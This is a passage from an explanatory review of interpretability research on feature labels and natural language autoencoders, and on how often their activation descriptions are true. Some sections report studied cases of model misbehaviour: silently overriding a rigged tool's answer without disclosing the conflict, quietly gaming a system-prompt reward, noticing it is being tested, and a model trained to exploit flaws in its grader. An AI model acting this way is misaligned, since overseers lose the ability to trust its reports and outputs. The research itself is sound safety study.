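Hewitt and colleagues consider the objection that a long enough description in existing words would always be enough. They grant that this may be possible, but answer that people couldn't say much about houses if they had to describe one each time. This is a good argument for naming concepts that recur, but a weaker one for naming a feature like "*stop* after *don't* or *won't*", which those five ordinary words already describe exactly. A new name also helps only people who have learned what it refers to.

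### Features that get their meaning from one another

Grindrod questions a different assumption, that features are basic units of meaning from which the meanings of words are built. For example, the meaning of "king" might consist of "masculine", "royal" and "leader". Grindrod defends holism, the view that an expression gets its meaning from its relations to other expressions. Language models seem to fit this view because they place words with similar meanings close together. Two models can have entirely different internal dimensions and still represent a word the same way if its nearest neighbours are the same.

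An SAE can rebuild activations from features, but that doesn't refute holism. Grindrod imagines printing every English word on its own sheet of paper and cutting each sheet into ten columns. Many columns would be identical, and the words could be rebuilt by combining columns, but a shared column would reveal nothing about what the words mean. SAE features are more promising than these columns because many are interpretable, so Grindrod looks at what they contain.

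For example, four features in a small SAE were noticeably active on "growing" in the phrase "growing grim about the mouth" from *Moby-Dick*. They concerned forms of "grow", words ending in "-ing", words that come before "me" or "myself", and verbs applied to parts of the body. These describe the word's role in the sentence well, but the first gives nearly all of its meaning and is hardly more basic than the word itself. A random sample of 25 features from Gemma 2 2B included features for salt, roofs, air conditioning and aviation regulations, which are also unlikely building blocks for other meanings. The most general features of a Matryoshka SAE were not clearly better.

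Grindrod concludes that features are further points in the same network as words, with their own neighbours. A label would then be precise enough when it distinguishes a feature from its neighbours. "Starts with S" would need the exception for "short" only if the dictionary also had a "short" feature. McCann's proposed discrimination score, which tests a label against a feature's closest neighbours, would suit this view better than a score based on random texts.

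But the holist also needs separate parts, even if they aren't basic ones. Features are directions in a continuous space, so there is always another between any two, and infinitely many of them could not form a network of distinct points. Grindrod answers that nothing meaningful lies halfway between salt and air conditioning, so meaning is at least partly discrete. This relies on an intuition about distant concepts, which is much less clear for close ones like "blue square" and "blue", or "cars" and one model of car. Those close cases are the ones where people disagree about how fine a label should be.

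The argument is also about what words mean rather than how the model produces text. A feature for salt may be a poor building block for the meanings of other words and still be a distinct cause of what the model writes next.

### Evidence that could decide between the views

If natural parts exist, different tools should find the same ones. Researchers could train SAEs of several sizes and designs on one model, compare their features with each other and with the model's neurons, and look for parts that recur with the same causes and effects. They would need to repeat this on a network with random weights, because Heap and colleagues found that SAEs can get high interpretability scores on such networks too. Agreement between tools is evidence for natural parts only if it is clearly greater in the trained network.

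A fair count of a neuron's jobs would set the threshold for a separate job in advance, include weak activations, and apply the same rule to random directions and SAE features. The labelling study that inneratom-ai plans to run to check the 90% estimate could do part of this. The count also depends on the texts used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests testing Goodfire's descriptions on gibberish, patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, system prompts, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and rare tokens that cause strange behaviour. If a neuron has one job on ordinary text and another on these inputs, a label based only on ordinary text would look more precise than it is.

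Interventions could test whether a part is atomic. For a "blue square" feature, a researcher would reduce only the component it shares with other blue things, then ask the model about the object's colour and shape. If only the colour answers changed, the feature would contain two parts that the model can use separately. If the colour and shape answers always changed together, "blue square" would be one part, even if a meta-SAE could easily split its direction.

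The online post *in search of natural features* proposes another test, which needs no dictionary. It suggests looking for directions along which the model actively corrects errors, on the grounds that a direction the model restores after a disturbance is important to the model itself and not just to the researcher's tool. If these directions matched neurons, or the features of one size of SAE, researchers would have a reason to judge labels at that size. If they matched neither, or formed a continuous range, a label for an SAE feature would be incomplete without the size and sparsity of its dictionary.

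## Do more detailed descriptions stay true?

A longer description can include the exceptions and context that a short label like "plural nouns" leaves out. If it is written in ordinary sentences, it also needs no dictionary of features, so nobody has to choose the dictionary's size. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method, developed at Anthropic, that writes such descriptions. They are far more detailed than any feature label, but many of the details are false.

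### From an activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, takes an activation vector from one layer and writes four or five short passages about it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only those passages and tries to reproduce the vector. If **h** is the activation, z is the text and R(z) is the reconstructor's output, training minimises the average squared error:

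$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{h} - R(z)\|^2$$

Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{h}-\bar{\mathbf{h}}\|^2}$$

An FVE of 0 means the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means a perfect reconstruction.

This loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. When the researchers started from plain copies, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, so they first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which read snippets of text and listed what a language model would probably be "thinking about" as it predicted the next words. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training, which made a description more likely if it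 led to a better reconstruction, raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that starting with another model's guesses may bias what the verbalizer writes.

The descriptions are connected to what the model does. When Claude Opus 4.6 had finished the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse" instead, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the results. About half the time, this changed the rhyme, usually to "mouse" or "house".

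### Themes are right more often than details

To measure how often the descriptions were true, the researchers ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked out the claims it could check against the text and judged each one. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) gives the resulting figures, shown here with examples of each kind of claim from a text about Korean historical records.

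| Kind of claim | Example | Share judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text concerns records of the Joseon dynasty | 64% |
| Named person or thing | The text mentions a figure named Jungjong | 28% |
| Specific detail | The text contains a particular quotation | 24% |

Even the false claims were usually related to the text. In the Korean example, the description mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the Korean title of the dynasty's official annals. That title did not appear in the text, so the claim was wrong, but it was close to the text's subject. A reader who concluded only that the text was about Korean history would have been right.

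Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, therefore recommends reading the descriptions for their themes. Following this advice makes a detailed description more reliable because the reader treats it as a coarse one.

### Why false details survive training

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected the reconstructor to rely less on false claims than on true ones, and tested this by deleting one claim at a time. Removing true claims increased the reconstruction error more than removing false ones. Among false claims, removing those related to the text increased the error more than removing unrelated ones. These differences held only on average, so the change in error is a poor guide to whether any single claim is true.

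The researchers also produced descriptions for the last ten tokens of each text, and found that claims in the final description were more likely to be true if they had appeared in earlier ones. But neighbouring activations contain much of the same information, so the verbalizer could repeat the same mistake at each. A broad claim such as "Korean history" is also more likely to recur than a precise one, so repetition may partly measure breadth.

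The researchers then rewrote whole descriptions. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their parts or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, which suggests that the reconstructor uses the ordinary meaning of the words rather than a hidden code. Condensing a description to two or three sentences lowered it substantially. So did removing claims that contradicted each other, even though such claims can't all be true.

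Detail therefore carries information about the activation even when it is false. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, give an example in which the source text states that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA correctly described the text as being about someone's real name, but gave that name as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but the last two surnames share several letters with "Grizzell", which could help a reconstructor narrow down the activation.

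Two experiments by Zhang and Turner show that training can remove a repeated sentence from an NLA's summaries but leave false claims in them. In the first, every starting summary ended with the statement that Carthage must be destroyed. Training removed this sentence within 100 steps, probably because it was the same for every activation and so carried no information. In the second, Claude filled the starting summaries with false statements. The resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an ordinary NLA, even though only 0.7% of its claims were true of the text, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary one. Its FVE may have stayed high because Claude had usually quoted the last words of the text correctly, even when it made up the rest. An NLA that started from only the final paragraph of each summary, which described the last token, reached 0.67.

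Zhang and Turner used a fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a fifth of the usual number of documents, so their low rates of true claims may not apply to larger NLAs. But Lek and colleagues found a similar problem in the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. The source text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of their claims. This measure is strict, since it could count a correct statement about what the model predicts next as unsupported.

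The same descriptions were also informative enough that a judge given only the description could pick the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. To check that the judge wasn't just recognising the topic, Lek and colleagues used pairs of similar sources, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". Early in training, the judge gave the right answer about two to three times as much probability with the correct description as with the description of the other source. After a few hundred steps, it gave three to eleven times as much. Over the same period, the share of unsupported claims rose in the NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained themselves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that false claims stayed at about the same level, but better reconstruction did not make the descriptions more truthful in either study.

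### The tool that answered 492

A description can still be a good source of hypotheses. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave it an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code tool that researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict.

The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool and then relied on it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph. Features for "ends in 91" were active while the model was reading the problem. When the model wrote its reply, these features outweighed an "ends in 92" feature on the tool's output. The model attended to both numbers, but more strongly to the one it had computed itself.

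The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had noticed the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. The graph shows which number determined the model's output, which supports the claim that the model relied on its earlier answer. It doesn't show whether the model intended to hide the other number, so it doesn't establish what the references to deception meant.

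### Claims about the input and claims about thinking

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the tests of true and false claims cover only statements about the input text. A reader can check whether a text mentions King Jungjong, but can't tell from a transcript whether a model was "planning to mislead the user". The verbalizer's error rate may be higher or lower for the second kind of claim.

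Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that accurate reconstruction can't fill this gap. They imagine a description with two parts. One part lists apologetic words that activate a state, such as "unfortunately", and the other interprets the state as the model's decision to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the list of words to identify the activation. If the interpretation were false, the score would fall only as far as its wording moved the reconstruction away from the target. They interpret the deletion test the same way. If the reconstructor were responding to whether claims are true, it should not matter whether a false claim was related to the text.

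This matters most for evaluation awareness, which Anthropic also measures with NLAs. The researchers took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. They found awareness on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, in 16% of the transcripts from a test of destructive coding, and in less than 1% of real conversations. Steering the model towards or away from awareness changed the measure as expected, and rewriting the test prompts to be more realistic tended to lower it.

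These results are good evidence that something in the activations distinguishes tests from ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld object that a state that tracks artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond to the same changes, so the results don't show that the model believes it is being tested. One phrase that counted as awareness, "Consistent with swebench task format", refers to a format. Probes for evaluation awareness had the same weakness when they responded to a prompt's layout. The percentages also depend on how many tokens the researchers sample, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise using them only to compare conditions.

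Editing a description gives stronger evidence. In one experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the NLA's description so that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward, then steered the model with the difference between the two versions. The model gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random vector. Unlike the change from "rabbit" to "mouse", this edit didn't introduce the answer the model went on to give.

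Šekrst and Geld accept that the state influenced the choice, but point out that the state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

### Paying for truth

The original loss doesn't reward truth, so researchers have tried adding a reward that does. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, first penalised false claims throughout the training of an NLA for Qwen3-8B. This made false claims rarer but the descriptions vaguer. For example, one source text was a notice for an event for students of Korean, with Cornell gift cards as the prize. The ordinary NLA connected the event with UC Berkeley and Loyola, neither of which the notice mentioned. The NLA trained with the penalty named no university,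 and described an academic event involving Korean language or culture in a "likely university setting".

Adding the reward only for the last 50 training steps, after 500 ordinary ones, worked better. In this version, a judge rewarded true claims, penalised false ones and gave almost no credit for vague truths. The descriptions became substantially more accurate about the text, while their vagueness rating rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. They also became less likely to mention a concept that the researchers had added to the activations. The judge ignored claims about the model's inner state because it couldn't check them, so this reward doesn't directly train the verbalizer to describe that state truthfully.

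A simpler reward would count how many of the names and numbers in a description occur in the source text. That would discourage invented names, but a description could still attach the right name to the wrong person or event.

Lek and colleagues instead changed what counts as a good reconstruction. The usual reward depends on the reconstructor's single best guess, which can make useful information look worthless. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and a description rules out up and down. The best single guess is the average, which is zero with or without the description. Their method, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards the description for helping to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between up and right, the reconstructor can use the same description to tell that the activation points right.

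The table gives the share of claims that the source contradicted or did not support.

| Model | Usual reward | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

A judge could classify the source texts from the descriptions about as well as before, so the improvement didn't come from leaving out information. But most claims still lacked support. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) proposes training the model under study so that researchers can verify claims about its activations. The paper evaluates whether each claim is true of the activation, but not whether it describes what the model goes on to compute.

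### Training a model to avoid vague labels

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, faced a similar choice between detail and accuracy with labels for single features. They trained a language model to write a feature's label from its direction, without example texts. This training required good labels, which were scarce. The researchers inspected 200 random features from one SAE for Gemma 3 27B and found no coherent pattern in the top examples of 155. Neuronpedia's labels were accurate for 23 of the other 45, so only 11.5% of the sample had both a clear pattern and an accurate label.

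They therefore had another model filter the training labels. It scored each label's specificity from 1 to 5, usually giving no more than 2 to a "vague umbrella label" such as "sentence endings". To pass, a label had to score at least 4 and fit at least 87.5% of the examples, and the examples had to share a clear pattern.

The trained model sometimes wrote more precise labels than the published ones. For a feature that was most active on the word "forever", Neuronpedia's label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states", and the new label was "forever". However, the researchers selected such cases by hand. Their main measure was agreement with the published labels, which ranged from 52% to 81% on three sets of test features for the best model. Two labels could count as agreeing even if one was much broader than the other, as with "nouns" and "plural nouns", so this measure can't show whether the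 labels have the right breadth. And because the model learned only from features with clear patterns, it might write equally precise labels for features without clear patterns.

### How could a detailed claim about thinking be shown to be true?

Researchers can plant a fact in a model and check whether a description reveals it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used twelve models trained to hint at a secret word without writing it. The verbalizers came from the original models, so they could not have learned the secret during training. Their descriptions still named the word at 14% to 27% of positions, though some of these could be guesses from the hints in the text. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) described the difference between the activations of such a model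 and its original, and recovered the word for most models. Using the difference should remove much of what the text alone contributes.

Hidden motives are harder to find. Anthropic had an AI agent investigate a model trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. Without access to the training data, the agent found this motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in fewer than 3% without one. The NLA started as a copy of that model, so its verbalizer may have drawn partly on its own knowledge.

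A claim about why a model did something also has to predict what the model would have done without that cause. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a mark beside a wrong option, then asked the same questions without the mark to find out whether it had caused the error. They tested whether a judge could tell from the NLA's description which errors the mark had caused. Performance on this test stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and none of their changes to the NLA helped. They also cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. A single activation may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

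For models with no planted answer, Šekrst and Geld propose editing only the clause that describes the model's thinking. If the reconstruction stays the same, the FVE is no evidence for that clause. If it changes, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether its behaviour changes as the clause predicts. The test must also include a rival claim with a different prediction if it is to answer their own objection about beliefs.

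In the tool case, the rival explanation is that the model was only relying on its earlier answer. The system prompt had described the tool's output as hidden from the user. If the model was using this to conceal the mismatch, it should mention the mismatch more often when the prompt states that the user can see the output. The change should make little difference if the rival explanation is right. Researchers could also edit the references to deception out of the description, steer with the difference, and check whether the model admits the mismatch more often than it does under random steering. If both results matched the concealment claim on many problems chosen in advance, they would support it well. If neither did, the evidence would support only the coarser statement that the model used the answer it had already worked out.
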